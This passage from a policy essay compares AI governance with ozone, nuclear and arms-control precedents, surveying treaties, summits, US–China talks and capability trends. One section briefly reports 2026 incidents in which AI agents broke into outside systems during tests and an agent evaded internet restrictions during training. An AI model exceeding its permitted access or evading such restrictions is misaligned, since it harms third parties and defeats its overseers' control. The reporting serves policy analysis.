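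Adjustments apply only to substances the protocol already covers. Adding a new group takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This limits what a majority can impose, but it also means countries go through the difficult negotiation over whether to control a substance only once, and can later decide how fast to cut it.

The protocol also bans its parties from trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries outside it. Suppose a country earns 10 units a year from exporting refrigerators made with CFCs, and switching to a substitute would cost it 4 units a year. If the treaty's members buy 30% of those exports, the country loses only 3 by staying out, so it has no commercial reason to join. If they buy two-thirds, it loses about 6.7, so it joins. Each new member shrinks the market left for countries still outside. The protocol could take effect only after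 ratification by countries with at least two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, which helped ensure that the restrictions would matter from the start.

Threats alone would have been unfair to poorer countries, which had used few CFCs and now faced higher prices for refrigeration. In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching away from CFCs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country has since ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization's statement *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

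The parties have usually treated missed deadlines as a practical problem. In 1995, Russia said it could not end CFC production on time. The parties asked it to report regularly and limit its exports. Foreign donors paid to close its factories, and production stopped by the end of 2000. That was later than the protocol required, but penalties might have driven Russia out of the agreement.

### Recovery and its limits

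By 2026 countries had phased out 99.5% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaties. In the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone was expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as WMO reports. These dates may change in the next assessment. Its executive summary is already out and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

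Recovery is hard to judge from a single year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the Antarctic. Paul Newman, a University of Maryland scientist who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, compared the pattern of recovery with models to separate the effect of ozone-depleting substances from natural variation. They attributed the recovery to the fall in these substances with 95% confidence.

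Measurements have also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Stations in Japan and South Korea helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Scientists discovered the problem without factory inspections, but the monitoring network has gaps. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties could not agree on arrangements for new stations when they met in Kigali in November 2026.

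One weakness dates from the original bargain, when negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products. They expected only about 0.5% to escape and production to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study which found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. At current rates, the emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years. The exemption seems to fit the pattern Rabitz describes, since it is an early concession that has lasted for decades after the reasons for it stopped being true.

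Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The treaty's existing institutions let the parties address a danger that its drafters had not planned for.

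Money is becoming a constraint. The protocol's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027–2029, as reported in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Governments agreed on $695 million, just over half the lower estimate, and only $360 million of that is new money. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

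### Why late rules could be strong

CFCs had been on the market for half a century by 1987, so Rabitz's theory would predict a treaty that changed little. Instead, the Montreal Protocol ended most uses of a class of chemicals. CFCs are the clearest exception to his argument among the technologies discussed so far, but the conditions for a treaty were unusually good.

A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Regulators could measure the output of a few factories much more easily than the leaks from millions of refrigerators. The same companies were also well placed to sell the substitutes. A phase-out could even help them, because it would stop competitors from undercutting the substitutes with cheaper CFCs.

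Substitutes, however, were available for only some uses. Sprays could use other gases or a simple pump, but in 1987 nobody was selling a good replacement for every refrigerator and air conditioner. DuPont had largely stopped its research on alternatives around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and expanded it again in 1986. Some alternatives therefore existed because companies expected a treaty. If governments wait for a cheap substitute before they regulate, companies may lose their main reason to develop one.

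The harm was also measurable, and it fell on the countries that had to act. An American government study in the late 1980s estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion over many decades, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. It also estimated that the United States, the biggest producer, would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if it had made the cuts alone. Such figures depend heavily on the value placed on a life, but the gap between benefit and cost is so wide that large errors would not change the conclusion that the cuts were in the country's own interest.

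These conditions also explain why lock-in mattered less. People wanted refrigerators and foam insulation and hardly cared which chemical was inside, and replacing it left most of the surrounding industry in place. Nuclear power is harder to replace because it supplies a large part of some countries' electricity, and even a safer reactor takes years and billions of dollars to build.

### What was ready beforehand

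| | Nuclear safety when Chernobyl exploded | CFCs when the ozone hole paper appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Draft text | Guidelines on notification and assistance, but no draft treaty on reactor safety | A signed framework convention and competing proposals for controls |
| Institution | The IAEA, which also promoted nuclear power | The UN Environment Programme, with a mandate to finish a protocol by 1987 |
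| Measurements | Radiation monitors in other countries, but no agreed way to measure how safe a reactor was | Ozone records from the 1950s onwards and production figures from companies |
| Affordable alternative | Other power stations or costly improvements | Ready for most sprays, and under development for other uses |

Kingdon's argument fits both cases. After Chernobyl, governments quickly turned two existing documents into law, but they wrote no binding rules on reactor safety until eight years later, when the alarm had faded. The ozone negotiators had a forum, a deadline and a list of options, so public concern could push them towards a stronger version of what they were already discussing.

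Preparation explains only part of the difference between the two cases. Even with a complete draft on reactor safety in 1986, governments would have had to decide who could order a power station to close, and most would probably have refused to give an outside body that power. Reactor safety was also harder to monitor, because a dangerous reactor may run for decades without an accident, whereas CFCs leave a trace in the air that scientists in other countries can measure every year.

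Chernobyl and the ozone hole differ in too many ways to show which form of preparation matters most, but they do suggest that one form cannot replace another. Officials can draft a text or set up a forum in a few months if they have to, as the experts in Vienna did in 1986, but they cannot go back and collect thirty years of measurements. Farman's team could recognise the ozone hole only because their colleagues had measured Antarctic ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs.

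## The international rules that exist for AI

Governments have less in place for AI than they had for ozone when the ozone hole appeared. By then, they had signed a convention and set a date for finishing a protocol. The first treaty written for AI has not taken effect, the strictest international law is regional, and most agreements between governments are voluntary. Neither the treaty nor the regional law covers military use. The table lists the main rules and talks as they stood in late November 2026.

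| Rule or process | Who has accepted it or must follow it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified by October | Not in force |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Companies that supply AI to the European market | Binding in stages since February 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Organisations that choose to adopt it | Voluntary |
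| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Between 28 and more than 80 countries | Not binding |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Not binding |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Political commitment |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | Parties to a 1980 weapons convention | No rules yet, talks continue to 2028 |

### A treaty waiting for ratifications

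The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, after two years of talks that also included the EU and 11 non-member countries, among them the United States. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, parties must ensure that nobody uses AI systems to undermine democratic institutions. They must also set transparency requirements, such as telling users when content is AI-generated.

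The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. In October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no other ratification. According to Eunews, the convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state. Its 27 countries have not signed individually, so the start date depends mainly on 15 other European signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if enough of them ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect before April 2027.

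A Council of Europe leaflet counts all the G7 members among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU. China has not signed.

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has promised to apply the principles, and Ukraine has promised to take other measures. The EU says it will apply the principles through its AI Act, so a company that already complies with the act would have to change little. A government that chooses other measures could do much less, because the convention only requires those measures to fit its purpose.

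Article 3 excludes national defence altogether and lets governments exempt work that protects national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. These exemptions probably made it easier for the United States, Britain and Israel to sign. They also cover some of the most worrying frontier AI scenarios, such as a dangerous model that a company is still testing.

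The convention does not limit what a model may be able to do. Parties must assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but each decides for itself. By Rabitz's criteria, the convention is binding but shallow, because its duties are imprecise and it has little beyond reports and meetings to make states comply.

### A European law that covers foreign companies

The AI Act took effect in August 2024 and applies to any company that places an AI system or model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025, it has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Providers must document how they built a model, give information to businesses that build on it, publish a summary of the training data, and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Providers have until August 2027 to comply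 for models that were already on the market when these duties began.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company using 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would pass this threshold in about 29 days. It must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

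Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply, but has to prove it another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Act is the nearest thing to a binding international rule on frontier AI, though its force comes from the size of the European market, and a company could avoid it by not selling there. The act exempts military systems. It also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. It is less clear how far the act's duties apply when a company uses a new model only internally.

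The EU has postponed another part of the act, the duties for high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants and AI that controls part of a medical device. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for products that already have safety rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The law that changed them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

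Late technical standards were the main official reason for the delay. Standards are meant to help rules keep pace with technology. The act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies were supposed to write specifications that defined such terms precisely. Regulators would presume that a company following an approved standard complied with the act. The Commission had originally asked for the standards by April 2025, but the committees did not finish in time.

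However, the EU could have let the duties begin without the standards, which are voluntary, and left companies to prove compliance in other ways. That would have been expensive, especially for small companies, and regulators might have disagreed about what proof was sufficient. Industry groups had also been asking for a lighter law, and the missing standards gave governments a respectable reason to agree.

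### What an ISO certificate covers

In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires an organisation to decide who is responsible, write a policy, assess risks and effects on people, check its own work and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation has these procedures and follows them. Some companies advertise that they meet the standard, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

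The auditor does not test whether a model is safe. The standard has no minimum accuracy, no list of dangerous abilities and no level of risk at which a company must stop. Suppose two companies find that their chatbots give wrong medical advice in 5% of answers. One delays its product, while the other decides the risk is acceptable, records its reasons and starts selling. Both could keep their certificates, because both assessed the risk and followed their own procedures.

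ESA's debris standard, by contrast, sets a numerical limit on collision risk. Nobody has an accepted way to calculate a similar figure for the harm a general-purpose model might do, so a management standard may be the most the committees could have agreed on in 2023. The management standard helps a customer see whether a supplier has anyone in charge of the problem, but it should not reassure a government about a particular model. European standards bodies have been writing a separate quality-management standard for the AI Act.

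### Summits and the United Nations

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits above which they would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

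The summits then moved away from safety. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, although China signed. In India in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that critics considered too general to protect the public. More countries joined as the texts required less of them, which Rabitz's theory would predict for a technology this concentrated.

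The promises companies made in Seoul are more specific, but each company writes its own limits and can rewrite them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its reasoning was understandable, because a pause by one company might only help a less careful rival, but a promise that lapses under competitive pressure is of little use when companies are competing to develop AI first.

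Other declarations come from bodies that deal with many subjects. The OECD adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G7 adopted its Hiroshima principles in 2023. In November 2025 the G20, a group of large economies, issued a declaration emphasising fair access and development at a meeting in Johannesburg that the United States did not attend. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argues that such norms are hard to change once they are set, and that the United States may end up following rules it did not help to write. That could happen if governments later turn the norms into laws or purchasing conditions. For now, the declaration contains no requirements precise enough for a company to violate.

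The United Nations has concentrated on building knowledge about AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make rules. The panel is to summarise the evidence each year without recommending policies. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The UN scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

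*Global Governance of AI*, an overview the campaign group Future of Life Institute published before the panel existed, found no international initiative for responding to AI emergencies or checking compliance. The panel does neither. It could still give governments a shared account of the facts before a crisis, as ozone measurements did. But much of the best evidence about frontier AI is inside companies, and the panel cannot require them to show it their models, whereas scientists could measure ozone without anyone's permission.

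### The 2026 incidents and calls to slow down

Some of that evidence came out in the summer of 2026, when AI agents reached computer systems outside their tests. An agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, for instance by writing and running code. In July, a large group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

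These incidents happened during testing and training, a stage that the Council of Europe convention and the AI Act mostly do not cover. No treaty in force required a government to warn others about them, whereas the 1986 convention requires a warning after a serious nuclear accident.

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. Between these pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

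Inviting evaluators is the easiest of Amodei's steps because a company can do it without waiting for its rivals. A coordinated slowdown would need nearly all the leading developers to take part, including Chinese ones. Competition law often forbids competitors from agreeing on how much they will produce, so companies might also need a government's permission to cooperate.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a milder agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, cannot be enforced in court, creates no obligations between states and does not cover developers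 in China. Other countries would benefit from it mainly if the auditors published what they found.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

Four days before the accord, Trump had finished a summit in Washington with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Officials had held preparatory talks in New York the previous weekend, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. The two leaders' public positions differed. On the morning of 24 September, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) relays. The same day, Xi called for safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

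Trump and Xi agreed on two modest measures. The American fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese release, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists the same two. The Americans said both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text continued to call it AI.

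Trump made clear that the agreement had limits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead. He added that the leading country does not open up its technology to the other.

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The 1986 nuclear convention also lacks a threshold, but it lists what a government must report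 and to whom.

EconoTimes reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. The summer's break-ins would fit that description, and the timing makes a connection plausible. But this is an inference, because the fact sheet's passage on the channel mentions no particular incident.

The Hugging Face case also shows how slow such a warning could be. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the victim had been Chinese, the US government could not have sent a useful warning through the channel for a week. The Soviet government, by contrast, knew about the Chernobyl accident before Sweden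 detected it. A government can warn others about a private company's model only after the company has noticed the problem and reported it.

### What the leaders agreed in November

On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said the dialogue had begun. Five days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times had expected this meeting to be the promised exchange on AI. If it was, the exchange was part of a conversation that also covered trade, drugs and Taiwan.

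It is hard to establish what they agreed about AI, because the most important claims come from different kinds of source:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The countries will hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel | Written statements by both governments in September |
| AI should always remain under human control | The Chinese account of the November meeting, as Xi's words |
| Both leaders want regulations | Trump, as reported by Fox News |
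| Humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in a television interview |

According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for more coordination on AI's safety risks. The White House had not yet issued its own account when RMF24's Polish report, *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026), appeared that day. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* includes Trump's claim about regulations.

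Bessent made the claim about military decisions on CNBC on 20 November and called the agreement a major achievement of the trip. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Its scope is also unclear. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first applies it to "any military decisions" and then says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, a general could order an attack and let software choose every target.

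The two governments can put such things in writing when they want to. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of their meeting. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and President Putin signed off on a joint declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. But in February 2026 the United States and China declined to endorse a non-binding declaration on military AI that 35 other countries supported at a summit in Spain.

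An unwritten understanding may still be useful if commanders on both sides know about it, and it does not require inspections that either government would refuse. But it is easy to deny, and a later president would have no text to honour. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

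Rivalry has continued alongside the talks. In the CNBC interview Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence against them was for America to keep its lead. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted by Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage. China has less reason to accept those terms if it expects to catch up. It might still value an incident channel, which takes few resources and doesn't require either side to slow down.

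### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

For more than a decade, countries have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the blinding laser protocol. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to begin them at a conference in Geneva that November.

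The conference ended on 21 November without accepting the proposal. Countries agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the text leaves open whether future measures will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but admitted that others might see the glass as half empty, as campaigners mostly did.

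Nearly 100 of the more than 120 countries at the talks had wanted binding rules quickly, according to Mother Jones (2026). That would have been enough under the usual two-thirds rule, but the weapons convention works by consensus, so the United States, Israel and Russia could block them. Campaigners blamed Russia in particular for obstruction. Everyone accepted the decision to continue the talks until 2028 because it did not settle the main disagreement.

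Requiring consensus has an advantage in this case, because any treaty would need the agreement of some of the leading developers of the weapons. Supporters of a ban on landmines instead went outside the same convention and wrote their own treaty in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. The ban made landmines much less acceptable and probably reduced their use even by countries that didn't join. But several of Russia's neighbours have withdrawn from the treaty since 2025 because they want the mines for their defence.

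Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, or start negotiations through the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to three. But voting for a resolution commits a government to little, and some of the governments that voted for this one would hesitate to give up a weapon their rivals were keeping.

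Autonomous weapons are also closer to wide use than blinding lasers were in 1995. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to a target. These drones are only partly autonomous, because a person has usually chosen the target. But a software update could remove the person from that decision without changing the drone's appearance, which inspectors would find very difficult to detect. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted countries to draft binding rules within a year. Countries now have two years, and could meet the new deadline with a voluntary text.

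## Which precedents apply to AI, and what they recommend

The talks on autonomous weapons may last until 2028, and the AI in the weapons will keep changing while they continue. People who want faster progress often propose copying an existing institution. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that in 2023 three founders of OpenAI suggested an agency like the IAEA for the most powerful systems. Others would rather copy the open standards of the internet or the biologists' pause of 1974. Each proposal assumes that AI shares the features that made the older technology's rules work.

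### AI beside the earlier technologies

| | Frontier AI | Nuclear technology | Engineered organisms | Satellites | Solar geoengineering | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | 32 countries with power reactors, nine with weapons | Thousands of laboratories | Many owners, few launching countries | None yet, perhaps two dozen governments | A few large producers |
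| Visibility | High for large data centres, low for the work inside | High for large plants and tests | Low | High, except for what is inside | High in use, low in preparation | High, because the air carries traces |
| Cost of entry | Very high to lead, much lower to follow | Very high | Often low | High but falling | Roughly $10 billion a year | Moderate |
| Civilian value | High, in almost every industry | High, mainly electricity | High, mainly medicine and farming | High | Cooling, if it works | High in the 1980s |
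| Reversibility of harm | Varies widely | Low after a large release | Low if they spread in the wild | Low in high orbits | Low if a long programme stops suddenly | Recovery takes decades |
| Substitutes | Few for general models | Other power stations | Many for crops, fewer for some medicines | Cables and ground networks for some uses | Emission cuts, which work more slowly | Available for nearly all uses by now |
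| Speed of change | Months | Decades | Years | Years | Slow so far | Slow |

Several of the entries for AI are open to dispute. Only a few companies can afford the thousands of specialised chips that the best models need. But Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, doubts that chips, data or software give anyone real control, because others can make, steal or copy them, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The disagreement is partly about which models matter. A rule on the most capable models has to bind only a handful of companies, but one that covers what last year's models could do may have to reach thousands of users.

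How visible a training run is depends on what an observer needs to know. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes a large training run as a reasonably visible industrial event, since it needs chips, power and a lot of coordination. Both can be right, because satellite photographs can show a data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

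The harm is easiest to reverse when a company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can switch it off. If someone copies the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make it work), nobody can recall every copy. A leaked model is more like an organism released into the wild than a reactor that an operator can shut down.

The entry on substitutes may be too pessimistic. Nothing else does everything a general-purpose model does, but a treaty could restrict a dangerous ability without requiring a substitute for the whole model. Refrigerator owners could do without CFCs, and most of an AI company's customers would not notice if its model could no longer help design a virus. A dangerous ability is much harder to replace when it is also the one customers pay for, such as writing software without supervision.

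### Four analogues

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He rated each older technology on its security or safety risks, its military uses, the cost of competing, and whether governments could control something physical. He then matched three possible futures for AI with the kinds of governance they might need:

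| If AI is... | It might need... |
|---|---|
| Dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor | An international agency, as for nuclear technology |
| Not very risky | Standards written mainly by industry, as for the internet |
| Dangerous but cheap to build | Shared norms, developed by scientific bodies that researchers trust, as for genetic engineering |

Vermeer uses encryption, which scrambles data so that outsiders cannot read it, as a warning about controls on software. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but determined users abroad still got it and American companies lost sales. Engineers also added weaker "export-grade" versions to common standards, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice in 2023. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any plan that depends on stopping the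 spread of software or model weights.

His rating of genetic engineering as a technology without military uses is hard to accept, because he reaches it only by treating biological weapons separately. That leaves out the main reason the Biological Weapons Convention is so hard to verify, so his comparison is more useful for research accidents than for deliberate misuse.

All three of his futures could also occur at once. A new model may be dangerous and expensive, while simpler AI tools carry little risk. As methods improve and chips get cheaper, many more people gain the expensive model's abilities, and an agency designed for a few large developers can no longer control them. Nuclear-style controls might therefore gain time for AI without giving lasting control.

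Vermeer also thinks a pause is unlikely to succeed unless people agree on the risk it is meant to address. A 2023 open letter called for a pause on the largest AI experiments, and even many of its signatories ignored it. He concedes that a serious incident could change this. The break-ins of 2026 have brought some company heads closer to agreement, but governments have not followed.

### How five security agreements dealt with violations

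*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements and, for each, a case in which a state broke or undermined it. The table's entry on the expiry of New START comes from *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

| Arrangement | Means of checking | Problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
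| IAEA | Inspections of nuclear sites | An opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 | Inspections, sanctions and a 2015 deal that the United States left in 2018 |
| START treaties on nuclear arms | Inspections, satellites and data exchange | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 | The last treaty, New START, expired in February 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, and Russia shielded it in the UN Security Council |
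| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports | Exchange of information | Russia blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods | Other members set up controls of their own, as they had no procedure for expelling Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspectors | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme | A defector revealed it in 1989 |

The cases that Wasil and colleagues studied support a narrower claim than their conclusion that verification is essential. Inspectors confirmed what Iran was doing after others had exposed it, and defectors revealed the Soviet programme. An AI agreement should therefore protect employees who report violations, which would cost little and require no new way to inspect a model. States have also complied with the blinding laser protocol, which the study did not cover, without inspectors.

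The study is more convincing on enforcement. The IAEA can report a country to the Security Council but cannot impose sanctions itself. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so an AI agency that relied on the council could do little about either of them.

### Six doublings in two years

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long each task would take a skilled person. Anthropic estimates that by this measure, task length has been doubling roughly every four months, having previously doubled every seven months. Anthropic's models went from tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025 to tasks of 12 hours a year later.

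At that rate, task length would double six times (24 ÷ 4) during a two-year negotiation, growing by a factor of 2⁶ = 64. If models could complete 12-hour tasks when the talks opened, by the end they could complete tasks of 768 hours, or about 19 forty-hour weeks.

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. According to the LessWrong forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, METR's estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed its set of tasks.

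| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 times |
| 165 days | 4.4 | 22 times |
| 131 days | 5.6 | 48 times |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times |

The measurements are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes its confidence intervals as very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the upper limit was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Most of the tasks involve software, so they may be a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at diplomacy or laboratory work.

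The factor of 64 is an extrapolation, not a forecast. Anthropic, which sells the models, says it has seen no slowdown but accepts that a shortage of chips or energy could cause one. Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argues that part of the recent speed came from rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and that this spending cannot keep growing so fast. But a METR employee admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made only a month earlier already looked much too conservative.

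A task 64 times as long does not mean 64 times the danger, either. The main point for negotiators is that even at the slowest rate in the table, task length grows elevenfold in two years. A treaty that listed the dangerous abilities of today's models would probably be out of date before it took effect, unless progress slowed sharply.

### The argument for agreeing before a crisis

The argument for early agreement has four premises:

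1. AI could plausibly cause serious harm across borders.
2. Waiting raises the cost of control.
3. Governments can write useful rules now.
4. Rivals would keep them.

The argument depends on all four premises. Someone who gave each an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, would put the chance that all four are true at about 41%. That may be enough to justify a light rule but not a very burdensome one.

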